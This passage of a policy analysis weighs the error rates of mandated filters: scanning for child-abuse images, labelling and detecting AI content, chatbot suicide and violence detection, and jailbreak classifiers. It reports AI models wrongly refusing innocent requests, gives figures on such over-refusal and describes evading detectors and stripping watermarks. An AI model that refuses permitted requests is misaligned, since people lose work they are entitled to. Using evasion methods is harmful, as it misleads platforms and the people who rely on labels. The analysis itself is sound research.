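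Some reports that count as correct identify the wrong person, as in the 2,300 North Rhine-Westphalia cases in which someone posted real abuse images from hijacked accounts. If the BKA classed all of those reports as relevant, counting them as incorrect instead would lower the break-even ratio from 1.07 to 1.02, and they come from only one of Germany's sixteen states. The scientists were right that attackers could get innocent people accused in large numbers. But these attackers didn't need to fool the matching software, so better software would not have stopped them. The prosecutors who have to read such referrals are already working at capacity, according to Wilde.

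### What a correct report achieves

A break-even ratio close to 1 is easy to accept if a correct report often leads police to a child in danger. Austria received 18,276 reports in 2024 and identified six children from NCMEC reports. Sweden received 23,834 and counted 118 identified children. That is one child for about every 3,000 reports in Austria and every 200 in Sweden. If half the reports concerned nothing criminal, as in Germany, Austria would have about 1,500 wrongful reports for each identified child and Sweden about 100.

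Many people would accept 100 wrongful reports to find one abused child if each report meant only that a police officer opened a file and closed it again, but far fewer would accept 100 house searches. Comparing wrongful reports with children found also leaves out some benefits. The child in a picture may live in another country, whose police then identify them, and reports can lead to convictions and to the removal of images that victims know are circulating. But police might have found some of the children anyway. The European Commission infers that voluntary reporting has helped to identify a significant number of victims, but concedes that the data don't allow a clear link between reports and convictions. Germany, for instance, counts victims without recording how police learned of them.

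### New images

Finding an uncatalogued image with a classifier could do more good than matching a known one, because the new image may show a child who is still being abused. But classifiers make far more mistakes than matching does, and the published error figures are confusing.

The European Commission cites Thorn, an American non-profit that develops such a classifier. Thorn's software can reportedly be set to a precision of 99%, which the Commission equates with a false positive rate of 0.1%. These are different quantities, and both figures can be correct only if at least 9% of the images in the test were abuse material. If 1 in 10,000 images were abuse material, as might be the case on an ordinary service, a false positive rate of 0.1% would give a precision of 9% at best.

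Researchers at the North Rhine-Westphalia cybercrime unit had tuned their classifiers to miss as little as possible, because an investigator searching seized material would rather look at too much than too little. Their false positive rates were 5 to 7%. A company would set the threshold higher and get fewer false alarms, but the scientists who signed the December letter see no prospect of a reliable system with error rates below "a few percent".

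The table applies these rates to a billion images from ordinary users, on the assumption that the classifier finds 80% of the new abuse images. Nobody knows how common such images are, so the table uses two base rates, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 370,000. The second is how often Microsoft identifies abuse material now.

| False positive rate | Innocent images flagged | Wrongful flags per correct one (base rate 1 in 10,000) | Wrongful flags per correct one (base rate 1 in 370,000) |
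|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the figure cited for Thorn) | 1 million | 12 | 460 |
| 3% ("a few percent") | 30 million | 375 | 14,000 |
| 6% (the research classifiers) | 60 million | 750 | 28,000 |

The German police had about one irrelevant report for each relevant one. To match that ratio at the lower base rate without human review, a classifier would need a false positive rate of about two in a million, which is 500 times lower than the figure cited for Thorn. If Microsoft ran a classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate on everything it screens, it would wrongly flag about 9.6 million items a year, compared with the 26,000 it now identifies as abuse.

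ECLAG (2023), a coalition of child-protection groups, rejects this kind of forecast. Its list of myths about the regulation includes the claim that searching for new material will lead to many false positives. Some evidence from Yubo, a social app on which teenagers meet new people, supports the coalition's view. Yubo's software looks for new abuse images and for grooming, and its moderators took no action on 13% of the flagged cases in 2024, down from 20% in 2023. With 87% of flags confirmed, the scanning does more good than harm unless a wrongful flag does almost seven times as much harm as a correct one does good.

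Yubo therefore seems to pass, but other services can't assume they would. An app that introduces teenagers to strangers attracts people who want to exploit them, so the base rate is probably much higher than on a general messaging service. Yubo also chooses its own threshold, so it can reach a high precision by flagging only the most obvious cases. A law that demanded a high detection rate would prevent this. The published figures don't show how many cases Yubo missed.

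### Can anyone know the error rate in advance?

Wilde objects that nobody can measure a classifier's accuracy on unseen material. This objection applies directly to the Commission's proposal because the proposal sets the same standard of reliability for listed and unseen images. Scanning fewer people, with better grounds for suspicion, reduces false alarms but does not make the software testable.

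Wilde draws on a method for estimating unseen species that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on ideas from Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species that turned up only once. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to an unseen species is about 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The method estimates how much is missing from the sample, but it can't describe the missing species. It also assumes that the butterflies don't change their behaviour to avoid the net, whereas offenders do change theirs to avoid detection.

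This objection is much stronger for misses than for false alarms. Nearly all ordinary pictures are innocent, so testers could run a classifier on volunteers' pictures and count how many it flagged, although they would need a great many pictures to confirm a very low rate. To measure the detection rate, they would have to use images that police had already found, which may differ from those that nobody has found.

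A legislator who doesn't know a classifier's detection rate can still assess it by assuming that it catches everything. At a false positive rate of 0.1% and a base rate of 1 in 370,000, even perfect detection leaves 370 wrongful flags for each correct one. Testing can therefore show in advance that some classifiers fail. Wilde is right that testing can't show with the same confidence that a classifier will pass, because that depends on how many unseen images it finds.

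### Grooming

Software that looks for grooming rates a conversation on several characteristics and combines the ratings into a probability. A moderator sees the conversations that score above the company's threshold. There seems to be a lot of grooming to detect. NCMEC's reports of grooming in the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024, though a report is not a confirmed case.

There is less evidence on errors in detecting grooming than in detecting images. Besides Yubo's figure, which combines grooming with new images, the European Commission cites a research review in which machine learning reached 92% accuracy. Accuracy is a poor guide when the target is rare. Suppose the software correctly classifies 92% of grooming conversations and 92% of innocent ones, and one conversation in 10,000 is grooming. In a million conversations, it would find 92 cases and wrongly flag about 80,000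 innocent conversations, or about 870 for each case it found.

Whether that is too many depends on what the service does next. If it only shows the child a warning about talking to strangers, a mistake does little harm, and protecting one child might justify hundreds of needless warnings. If it reports the other person to the police, the same error rate would be indefensible. Many of the wrongly flagged people would probably be teenagers flirting with each other, and a moderator would have to read what they wrote.

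### Scanning suspects or scanning everyone

The Parliament's plan changes the calculation because different people would be scanned. Suppose that 1 in 100 images in suspects' accounts is new abuse material. The classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 80% would then make about eight correct flags for each wrongful one, instead of one correct flag for every 12 or 460 wrongful ones. On those numbers, even a search for new images could pass the test, although the Parliament would allow only a search for known ones.

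A search limited to suspects can't find people whom nobody suspects yet. Companies' reports are often how the police first hear of an offender, and the Bundestag paper describes them as the basis for a considerable share of solved cases. General matching against a list keeps that benefit and, on the evidence so far, produces few false alarms. Its main drawback is still that software inspects everyone's messages.

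How much general scanning finds also depends on encryption. Reports about the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024, and NCMEC attributes part of the overall decline in reports it receives to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped scanning. If the final law exempts encrypted messages, offenders can move to encrypted services, and each detection on unencrypted ones will prevent less harm. If the law covers encrypted messages, the scanning software has to run on people's own phones, before a message is encrypted or after it is decrypted. The scientists compare this to putting a camera in every living room, while the Canadian Centre compares it to a smoke alarm.

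The lapse in the exemption between April and July 2026 could help measure what voluntary scanning adds. If some companies stopped scanning during the lapse and others continued, investigators could compare how many children and offenders they identified through each group before, during and after it.

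## Should platforms have to detect AI-generated content?

An image of child sexual abuse is illegal whoever made it, but most AI-generated material is lawful. People use the same tools to make birthday cards, adverts and forged videos of politicians. A law on AI content therefore has to specify whether platforms must detect AI-generated items or unlawful ones, since the two often differ. Even a perfect AI detector would flag a lawful birthday card made with AI. It would also miss a real nude photograph that a former partner posts without consent, which can be as unlawful as a forged one, and a video of a staged robbery, which can deceive people without any AI.

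Most of the new laws deal with the first question and call for a label, and a mistaken label usually does less harm than a mistaken removal.

### What the rules require of platforms

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must embed a hidden record in every file they generate and put a visible label on content that could confuse people. Platforms have their own duties under Article 6, which AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) gives in English:

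1. If the hidden record shows that AI generated the file, the platform labels it as AI-generated.
2. If there is no record but the uploader declares the use of AI, the label says that the content *might* be AI-generated.
3. If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, the label says that the content is *suspected* of being AI-generated.

Only the third duty requires a classifier. The graded wording is a good idea, because viewers can see how strong the evidence is.

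Chinese regulators have enforced the rules in repeated campaigns. In February 2026 they announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, though these covered fabricated stories and impersonations as well as missing labels (TechNode, 2026). In April they penalised those responsible for three services owned by ByteDance, according to Reuters' *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026). The rules also forbid harming other people through improper labelling, but these campaigns targeted too little labelling. China has no binding standard for how accurately platforms must detect AI content, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, from the newsletter ocpl (2026). Platforms that want to avoid penalties therefore have good reason to label too much.

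India's rules, in force since 20 February 2026, go further. A social media platform with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic. It must then check the answer by technical means before publication, according to Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*. Hidden records in a file can confirm some declarations that AI was used. But when an uploader says that a video is real and the file has no such record, the platform has little except a classifier to check the claim with.

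The Indian definition makes automated classification harder. According to SCC Online (2026), it covers realistic sound and pictures created or altered "using a computer resource", whether or not AI was involved, but exempts routine editing that doesn't materially change the meaning. Software that recognises AI output can't determine whether an edit changed what a photograph means. The penalties are also one-sided. A platform that knowingly permits unlawful synthetic content may lose its protection from liability for users' posts, according to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026), but removing content under the rules doesn't endanger that protection.

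Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form, and requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to label them. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to meet the marking requirement. A platform that only hosts other people's AI content has neither duty, according to Reed Smith (2026), a law firm that summarised the European Commission's July guidelines.

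A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Providers who sign must offer a tool, free in principle, that recognises their own system's output. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code restricts less reliable methods to specialists, such as detecting watermarks in free-form text. This should make it harder for a teacher or employer to use a doubtful result against someone.

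California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, requires large platforms from January 2027 to check files for provenance data in a widely used format and show users any they find. The proposed US NO FAKES Act would give people rights over realistic digital copies of their voice and appearance. Platforms would have to act on notices about such copies and use digital fingerprints to find the same material if it appears again.

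| Rule | What a platform must look for | Does it need a classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| China, since September 2025 | Hidden records, declarations and other traces of AI | Yes, for files with no record or declaration |
| India, since February 2026 | Whether the uploader's declaration is true | In practice, yes |
| EU Article 50, since August 2026 | Nothing, if it only hosts content | No |
| California, from January 2027 | Provenance data in the file | No |
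| NO FAKES Act (proposed) | Copies of material named in a notice | No, fingerprint matching is enough |

### Provenance records and watermarks

A *provenance record* is information attached to a file that shows which tool made the file and, in some systems, how people edited it later. The main industry standard, C2PA, adds a cryptographic signature so that software can check who issued the record and whether anyone has changed it. Reading the record takes little computation and rarely produces a false alarm, but the record can easily be lost when someone takes a screenshot, converts the file or exports it from an editing program, as ocpl describes.

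A *watermark* is part of the content. An image generator can adjust the pixels in a pattern too faint to see, which a detector with the right key can find. Text is harder to watermark because it has fewer places to hide a pattern. In a simple scheme, the generator uses a secret key to divide the possible next words in half, with a new division for each word, and slightly favours one half. The detector uses the same key to count how many words came from the favoured halves.

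A writer who doesn't know the key will pick favoured words about half the time. Suppose the watermark raises that share to 65%. In a 200-word text, the detector would find about 130 favoured words, which a human writer would reach by luck about once in 70,000 texts. In a 20-word text it would find about 13, which a human would reach about one time in eight. A text watermark can therefore be reliable for an essay but useless for a short comment. The EU's guidelines exempt short outputs from the marking duty.

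People can also remove watermarks. Ofcom (2026) tested common schemes and found that watermarks could be removed from images. Rewording a text breaks the pattern of word choices that serves as its watermark. In China, open-source programs and paid services on the shopping site Taobao strip visible labels, according to ocpl, and strong image compression can destroy invisible marks.

Each provider also has its own marks, so someone checking an unknown picture may have to run one provider's detector after another. The EU code is meant to solve this by requiring compatible systems by February 2027. Even then, these detectors won't identify pictures from generators whose makers don't add marks.

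Suppose 60% of AI items on a platform come from tools that mark their output, and half of those marks survive the upload. A platform that reads marks then detects 30% of AI items, so a missing mark doesn't show that a person made the item. Reading marks flags almost no human work, so it passes the break-even test even where AI content is rare. But people who want to deceive have the most reason to remove the marks, so the 30% will contain relatively few of the items that worry legislators most. Somebody could also cause a false alarm by adding an AI mark to a genuine photograph to discredit it, which may be why China's measures forbid fabricating labels as well as deleting them.

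### How accurate are classifiers?

Without a mark, a platform has to infer AI use from the content. The most detailed recent comparison of text detectors, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source one called RoBERTa. It used 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels. Four AI models each wrote a matching passage for every one.

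The table shows the results when all four detectors used the same threshold, a score of 0.5. The last column gives the lowest and highest miss rates across the four models.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa missed very little AI-generated text because it flagged nearly everything. It did little better when Jabarian and Imas gave each detector the threshold that maximised its detection rate minus its false positive rate in each type of text. RoBERTa still flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the type, while the commercial detectors never flagged more than 2.4%. These error rates are somewhat optimistic, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds using the same passages on which they measured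 the errors, which a platform can't do with future posts.

Short texts were harder to classify. On passages under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human writing, depending on the type of text, and GPTZero up to 3.3%. Originality.ai returned no score for some of these passages. The researchers also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to avoid detection. GPTZero then missed around half or more in most categories, and Originality.ai missed up to 21%, but Pangram still caught most of them.

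Pangram's result is impressive, but a test of 1,992 human passages can't establish a very low error rate. If the true rate were 0.15%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms. The Chinese social network Rednote receives over nine million posts a day, according to ocpl. If all of them were human-written text, an error rate of 0.15% would produce about 13,500 wrongful labels a day. The human passages also came from public collections that detector makers may have used in training, which would make the false positive rates look lower than they would be on new writing.

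A later test supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors on 495 passages by 99 established writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-generated. Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. Each detector caught at least 99% of the passages that newer AI models wrote from a simple prompt.

Epoch AI showed language models five passages by a particular author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Among AI detectors, Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Each missed about a quarter or more of the scientific imitations, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 that Google's Gemini wrote. Evading a good detector required only some examples and a slightly longer prompt, with no special software.

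These results support text detectors far more than they support the laws. India's rule doesn't cover text, and it mainly responds to concern about deepfake images, video and audio. Evidence on image detectors is less encouraging. ocpl cites research in which commercial detectors scored 91% on images that were entirely AI-generated but only 55% when AI had edited part of a real photograph. Other detectors lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from a generator they hadn't encountered in training. Both weaknesses matter for platforms, because they can't control which generators people use and a deepfake is often a real picture with one part changed.

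### Who gets falsely accused?

In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven text detectors on 91 essays written by non-native speakers for TOEFL, an English exam. On average the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but made very few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many early detectors treated predictable word choices as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to choose more common words.

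That figure shouldn't be applied to today's best detectors, which make far fewer mistakes overall. But neither recent test shows that the bias has gone. Jabarian and Imas don't separate native from non-native writers, and Epoch AI's human passages came from well-known authors, whose writing is probably the easiest to identify as human. GPTZero still relies on predictability, as Epoch AI notes, so the mechanism that Liang and colleagues identified could still affect some writers. A useful test would run the current detectors on new essays by second-language students and report the false positive rate for those essays separately.

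A flag can also do students a lot of harm. Australia's ABC News reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of academic misconduct in 2024, about nine in ten involving AI. The university dismissed about a quarter of the referrals after investigating. Some students waited months for a decision while the university withheld their results, and some had to hand over notes and search histories to show they had done their own work. The university stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

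The university dismissed a quarter of the referrals, but that isn't the detector's error rate, because referrals could rest on other evidence and a dismissal doesn't prove that the student wrote the essay. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, a web page by Turnitin's competitor Pangram, gives Turnitin's own figure for false positives as 0.51% of academic papers. Suppose a university receives 100,000 papers a year, AI wrote 10,000 of them, and the detector finds 90% of those. It would correctly flag 9,000 papers and wrongly flag about 460, so innocent students would come under suspicion even though 95% of the flags were correct. Using the detector would do more good than harm only if one false accusation does less than about 20 times as much harm as a correct flag does good. The harm could exceed that limit if a wrongly accused student loses a job offer while waiting for a result.

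Wrong labels on social media usually do less harm, but they still do some. Creators describe an AI badge as a "scarlet letter", according to YPulse (2026), and may lose advertising deals with brands that forbid AI. Chinese artists have started livestreaming their drawing to prove they did it themselves, as ocpl reports. Some people have made their writing less natural to avoid being flagged, according to OECD's *AI Content Detection Systems Mislabel Human Work, Causing Academic and Personal Harm* (2026).

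### When AI content is common

AI-generated content can be common. The music streaming service Deezer said in October 2026 that fully AI-generated tracks make up more than half of its uploads on peak days. Deezer labels these tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, but doesn't remove them all from the service.

The table shows what an ordinary, hypothetical detector would do if it screened 100,000 items in that setting and 100,000 in one where its target is rare. The detector finds 90% of its target and wrongly flags 5% of everything else, so it is much worse than the best text detectors.

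| | Half of the items are targets | One in 10,000 is a target |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 45,000 | 9 |
| Wrongful flags | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Precision | 95% | 0.2% |
| Wrongful flags that one catch must be worth | 0.06 | 556 |

The left column could describe a music service looking for AI tracks, and the right column a video site looking for forged footage of disasters. If a wrongful flag costs the uploader $100, a correct flag needs to be worth only $5.56 on the music service for filtering to break even, but more than $55,000 on the video site. A false report of an earthquake might do that much damage, but most AI videos wouldn't.

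A detector with high precision can still make many mistakes. On the music service, it would mislabel 2,500 human-made tracks a day. If the service deleted flagged tracks instead of labeling them, and each wrongful deletion cost a musician $1,000, each correct deletion would have to be worth about $56 to offset the losses.

A correct label may not be worth even $5.56. Deezer says that AI tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, so most of them have few listeners who could benefit from a label. Much of a label's value may come from stopping fraud, since Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, which typically means that somebody used software to play them and collect royalties. But a service can look for fraudulent plays directly, whether a track was made by AI or by a person.

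A law that required the same detector on every platform would cover services where AI content is uncommon, and their results would be closer to those in the right-hand column. The case for a mandate is therefore strongest where AI content is common, but those services often have commercial reasons to detect it without one.

### Intimate deepfakes

A platform doesn't need to know whether AI made a picture to deal with sexual deepfakes. Someone whose real intimate photograph circulates without consent needs the same remedy as someone whose face was pasted onto another body. An AI detector would miss the real photograph, and it would flag lawful AI-generated erotica that shows nobody real.

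In Britain, Ofcom's measure of May 2026 recommends that platforms and search services use hash matching to find intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones. Hash matching works the same way whatever an image's origin, so platforms do not need to determine whether AI made it. The measure was due to take effect in autumn 2026 if Parliament approved, according to MLex's *Platforms told to use detection tech against non-consensual intimate images in UK* (2026).

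Matching uploads against a list of known intimate images published without consent should produce few false alarms, as with known child abuse images, but the list is harder to get right. An analyst can usually see that a picture shows child abuse, but a picture of two adults doesn't show whether they agreed to its publication. The list therefore has to rely partly on reports, some of which may be false, as does the removal process under America's TAKE IT DOWN Act.

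AI also weakens matching. Someone harassing a classmate can generate a new picture from the same photograph each time a platform blocks the last one, and the new picture may not match anything on the list. Responding to complaints faster helps to some extent. India gives platforms two hours to act on a complaint about nudity or an artificially altered image, but by then the classmate's friends may have seen the picture.

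The EU has acted before content reaches platforms. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images, along with AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A ban on an app doesn't require anyone to scan uploads. Regulators can examine what an app does and hear its maker's side before they act, which nobody could do for every picture on a social network. They can still make mistakes, such as banning a general photo editor that a few people misuse, but they make far fewer decisions and can spend more time on each.

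Some people will run image generators on their own computers, where a ban on apps is hard to enforce. The ban still makes new images harder to produce, and the matching list limits how far a reported image spreads. Neither depends on a classifier that can tell AI pictures from real ones.

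## Should AI companies have to monitor conversations and agents?

A chatbot company's software has to process every message to answer it, so also checking messages for danger intrudes less than scanning what two people write to each other, at least until an employee or a police officer reads the conversation. If the check flags something, the company may show the user a helpline number, report the user to the police, refuse a request, or stop an AI agent partway through a task. An error rate that is trivial for one of these responses can be intolerable for another.

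### Helping suicidal users

Two American states already require some chatbots to respond to signs of suicide. New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, covers "AI companions", which hold sustained, personal conversations that simulate a human relationship. A company may offer an AI companion only if it has a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts" to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refers the user to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

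California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, also requires companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services, and it lets people sue if a violation injures them. Companies must measure suicidal thoughts by "evidence-based methods", but the Daily Journal points out that the law gives no guidance on what those are. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, according to Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*.

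A count of referrals can't show how well the detection works. It rises if more users are suicidal, but also if a company lowers its threshold and sends helpline numbers to people who are fine. A California Legislature analysis describes what appears to be an earlier version of the bill, which would have required regular independent audits. Auditors could have checked samples for both missed cases and unnecessary referrals.

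The best public figures on how often such conversations occur come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some people in both groups. About 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

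If a chatbot had a billion weekly users, 0.15% of them would be 1.5 million people. A detector that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag 1.35 million people correctly and about a million wrongly. Even if it wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would make only about seven wrong flags for each correct one. If a flag only displays a helpline number, most people would probably accept seven needless messages to reach one person who may be suicidal.

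These estimates are uncertain, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the figures a lot when something is this rare. Suppose the true share of suicidal users were 0.10%. A detector that found all of them and wrongly flagged 0.05% of the others would also produce a figure of 0.15%, unless the company corrected for its errors. Experts also don't always agree on the right response. Clinicians judging whether ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations were desirable agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. An auditor would face the same difficulty in deciding which responses were mistakes.

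Detectors also miss people. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its software had let through some content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated its seriousness. The company was adjusting the thresholds in response. This is probably the right direction when a detector triggers a helpline message, because the extra false alarms do little harm.

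### An interruption instead of a message

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the proposed Safe Social Media Act, would cover large chatbot services that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to harm themselves or seriously hurt somebody else, the service would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. The bill was still in committee on 5 December. In *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), MediaPolicy.ca expects the committee to turn to amendments in the new year.

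The bill's crisis duty is a mandated filter, because a chatbot can't interrupt people who express suicidal thoughts unless it checks every conversation for such thoughts. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, services would not have to monitor proactively for all harmful content, and clause 12 of the bill rules out a duty to search for "harmful content". But that term covers seven categories, including incitement to violence and non-consensual intimate images, and a private admission of suicidal thoughts normally belongs to none of them. The bill also exempts private messages on social media, but has no similar exemption for private conversations with a chatbot.

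When the detector is wrong, an interruption does more harm than a message. Under New York's law, a helpline number can appear beside the chatbot's answer and the conversation can continue. Under the Canadian bill, an interruption might disrupt the work of a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing a murder scene. Someone who is grieving but has no plan to die might take it as a rejection and stop talking. Seven wrongful interruptions for each correct one may still be acceptable, but that is less clear than it is for seven unneeded helpline numbers.

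For threats against other people, far fewer flags would be correct, because people planning violence are much rarer than people thinking about suicide. Neither the New York nor the California law covers such threats. A separate New York bill would have covered possible physical harm to others, according to LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A06767* (2025).

### Reporting users to the police

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's software had flagged the killer's ChatGPT account eight months earlier for possible violent misuse. About a dozen employees then reviewed the messages, according to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026). They banned the account but did not call the police. OpenAI told Canada's AI minister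 in a letter that it had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules required for a referral.

The killer also had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only later. The company then promised to notify police of credible threats even when a user names no target or time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. Its current criteria still refer to an "imminent and credible risk", but allow that a dangerous user may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack.

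British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to hand over the killer's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Sharma also wants the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held accountable. The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies to technology companies (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety*). Robert Diab, a law professor, thinks existing offences and Bill C-34 would be enough.

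Under Bill C-34, a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would publish guidelines on when a company "should" notify the national police, but the bill would not make these reports compulsory. The guidelines would apply where there are reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. That is a much lower threshold than credible and imminent planning.

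Suppose a law required companies to report every flagged user, and 1,000 of a chatbot's billion users were planning violence. A detector that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would produce 900 correct reports and about a million false ones, so only about one report in 1,100 would be correct. For suicidal users, the same detector was right more than half the time.

The argument for reporting anyway is that one missed killer can do more harm than a great many needless police checks. The table tests this using invented harm figures and assuming that society values preventing a death at $10 million. The last column shows what share of correct flags would have to prevent a death for the filter to break even.

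| What a flag leads to | Harm of one wrongful flag | Harm of wrongful flags per correct flag | Correct flags that must prevent a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crisis message | $0.10 | $111 | 1 in 90,000 |
| The police check their records | $100 | $111,000 | 1 in 90 |
| The police visit the user's home | $2,000 | $2.2 million | 1 in 4.5 |

A crisis message is much less likely than a police visit to stop a killer, but it has to succeed 20,000 times less often. Police visits would have to prevent a death in more than one in five correctly flagged cases. That seems unlikely, because many people who plan violence never carry it out, and the police can't always stop those who would. A check of police records falls in between, and reasonable people could disagree about it.

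This calculation assumes that every flag goes straight to the police. In the Tumbler Ridge case the detector worked, and the mistake, if it was one, was employees' later decision that the messages weren't serious enough to report. Requiring OpenAI to report more of what it had already found might have changed the outcome, but more detection would not have.

Suppose OpenAI's reviewers ban 10,000 accounts a year for similar messages, and one belongs to somebody who will kill eight people. If a report had an even chance of preventing that attack, reporting all 10,000 accounts would save four lives on average, worth $40 million on the same assumption. Reporting would do more harm than good only if each of the 9,999 needless reports did more than about $4,000 of harm. Even if every report led to a home visit, at $2,000 each, the benefit would exceed the harm. If there were 100,000 such accounts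 and still only one attacker, the threshold would fall to about $400, and home visits would do more harm than good.

As of late 2026, it is unclear how many such accounts there are. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* puts the number of child-safety reports it sent to the American clearing house in the first half of 2026 at 126,597. A similar count of violent accounts that reviewers considered, banned and referred to the police would help settle the Canadian debate more than any further detail about one killer's conversations. The reviewers had to compare the killer's banned account with all the similar accounts whose owners never hurt anyone, so the warning was less obvious to them than it looks in hindsight.

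Even voluntary guidelines could lead to defensive reports like those from banks, because a company can't be sure how the Commission would judge its silence after a shooting. A commentary on the bill in the Epoch Times similarly objects that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue would push AI companies to protect themselves at users' expense. This objection is stronger for the bill's binding duties than for the police guidelines. But it does point to a gap in the bill, whose clauses on chatbots set no penalty or limit for interrupting or reporting too many people.

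Monitoring can also do harm that counts of reports don't include. Users who think a chatbot may report them could stop confiding in it, including some whom a crisis message might have helped.

### Refusing dangerous requests

Developers also use filters to stop their models from helping with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks and similar projects. No law appears to explicitly require these filters. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce similar risks. Both leave the choice of safeguards to the company.

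The Canadian bill would come closer to a mandate. Chatbot services would have to reduce the risk that their chatbots communicate harmful content, including training or expertise that helps someone commit terrorism. A classifier is the obvious way to do that. The bill gives social media companies a similar duty but exempts them from taking measures that "unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression". The chatbot clause has no such exemption, so a chatbot company has less protection if it accepts a few more misses in order to refuse fewer innocent requests.

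Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published error rates for its own filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. One classifier checks the user's request and another checks the answer as the model writes it. The classifiers cut the success rate of artificial attempts to obtain forbidden information from 86% to 4.4%. They also made the model refuse an additional 0.38% of requests in real traffic and increased the computing needed to run it by 23.7%.

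*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a successor that reduced both refusals and computing. A lightweight first check looks at every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more computationally demanding classifier. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic and needed about a fortieth of the computing of a single classifier that examined every exchange in full.

Almost all real traffic is innocent, so these refusal rates are close to false positive rates. Suppose a service handles a billion requests, 100 of which are serious attempts to make a weapon, and the filter stops 90 of those. At the earlier system's rate of 0.38%, there would be about 42,000 wrongful refusals for each attempt stopped. At the newer system's rate of 0.05%, there would be about 5,600. If each wrongful refusal costs a user $1 of time to rephrase the question, stopping an attempt would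 have to be worth about $42,000 to justify the earlier system, or $5,600 to justify the newer one. Both sums are small beside the damage a biological attack could do, so this is an example of the very-large-harm case described earlier.

Filtering can add a lot to computing costs. If a company spends $1 billion a year running its models, a 23.7% increase adds $237 million. A large developer could absorb that increase, but a small one might not be able to, so a mandate written around the older kind of filter would give large developers an advantage.

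### Who gets refused?

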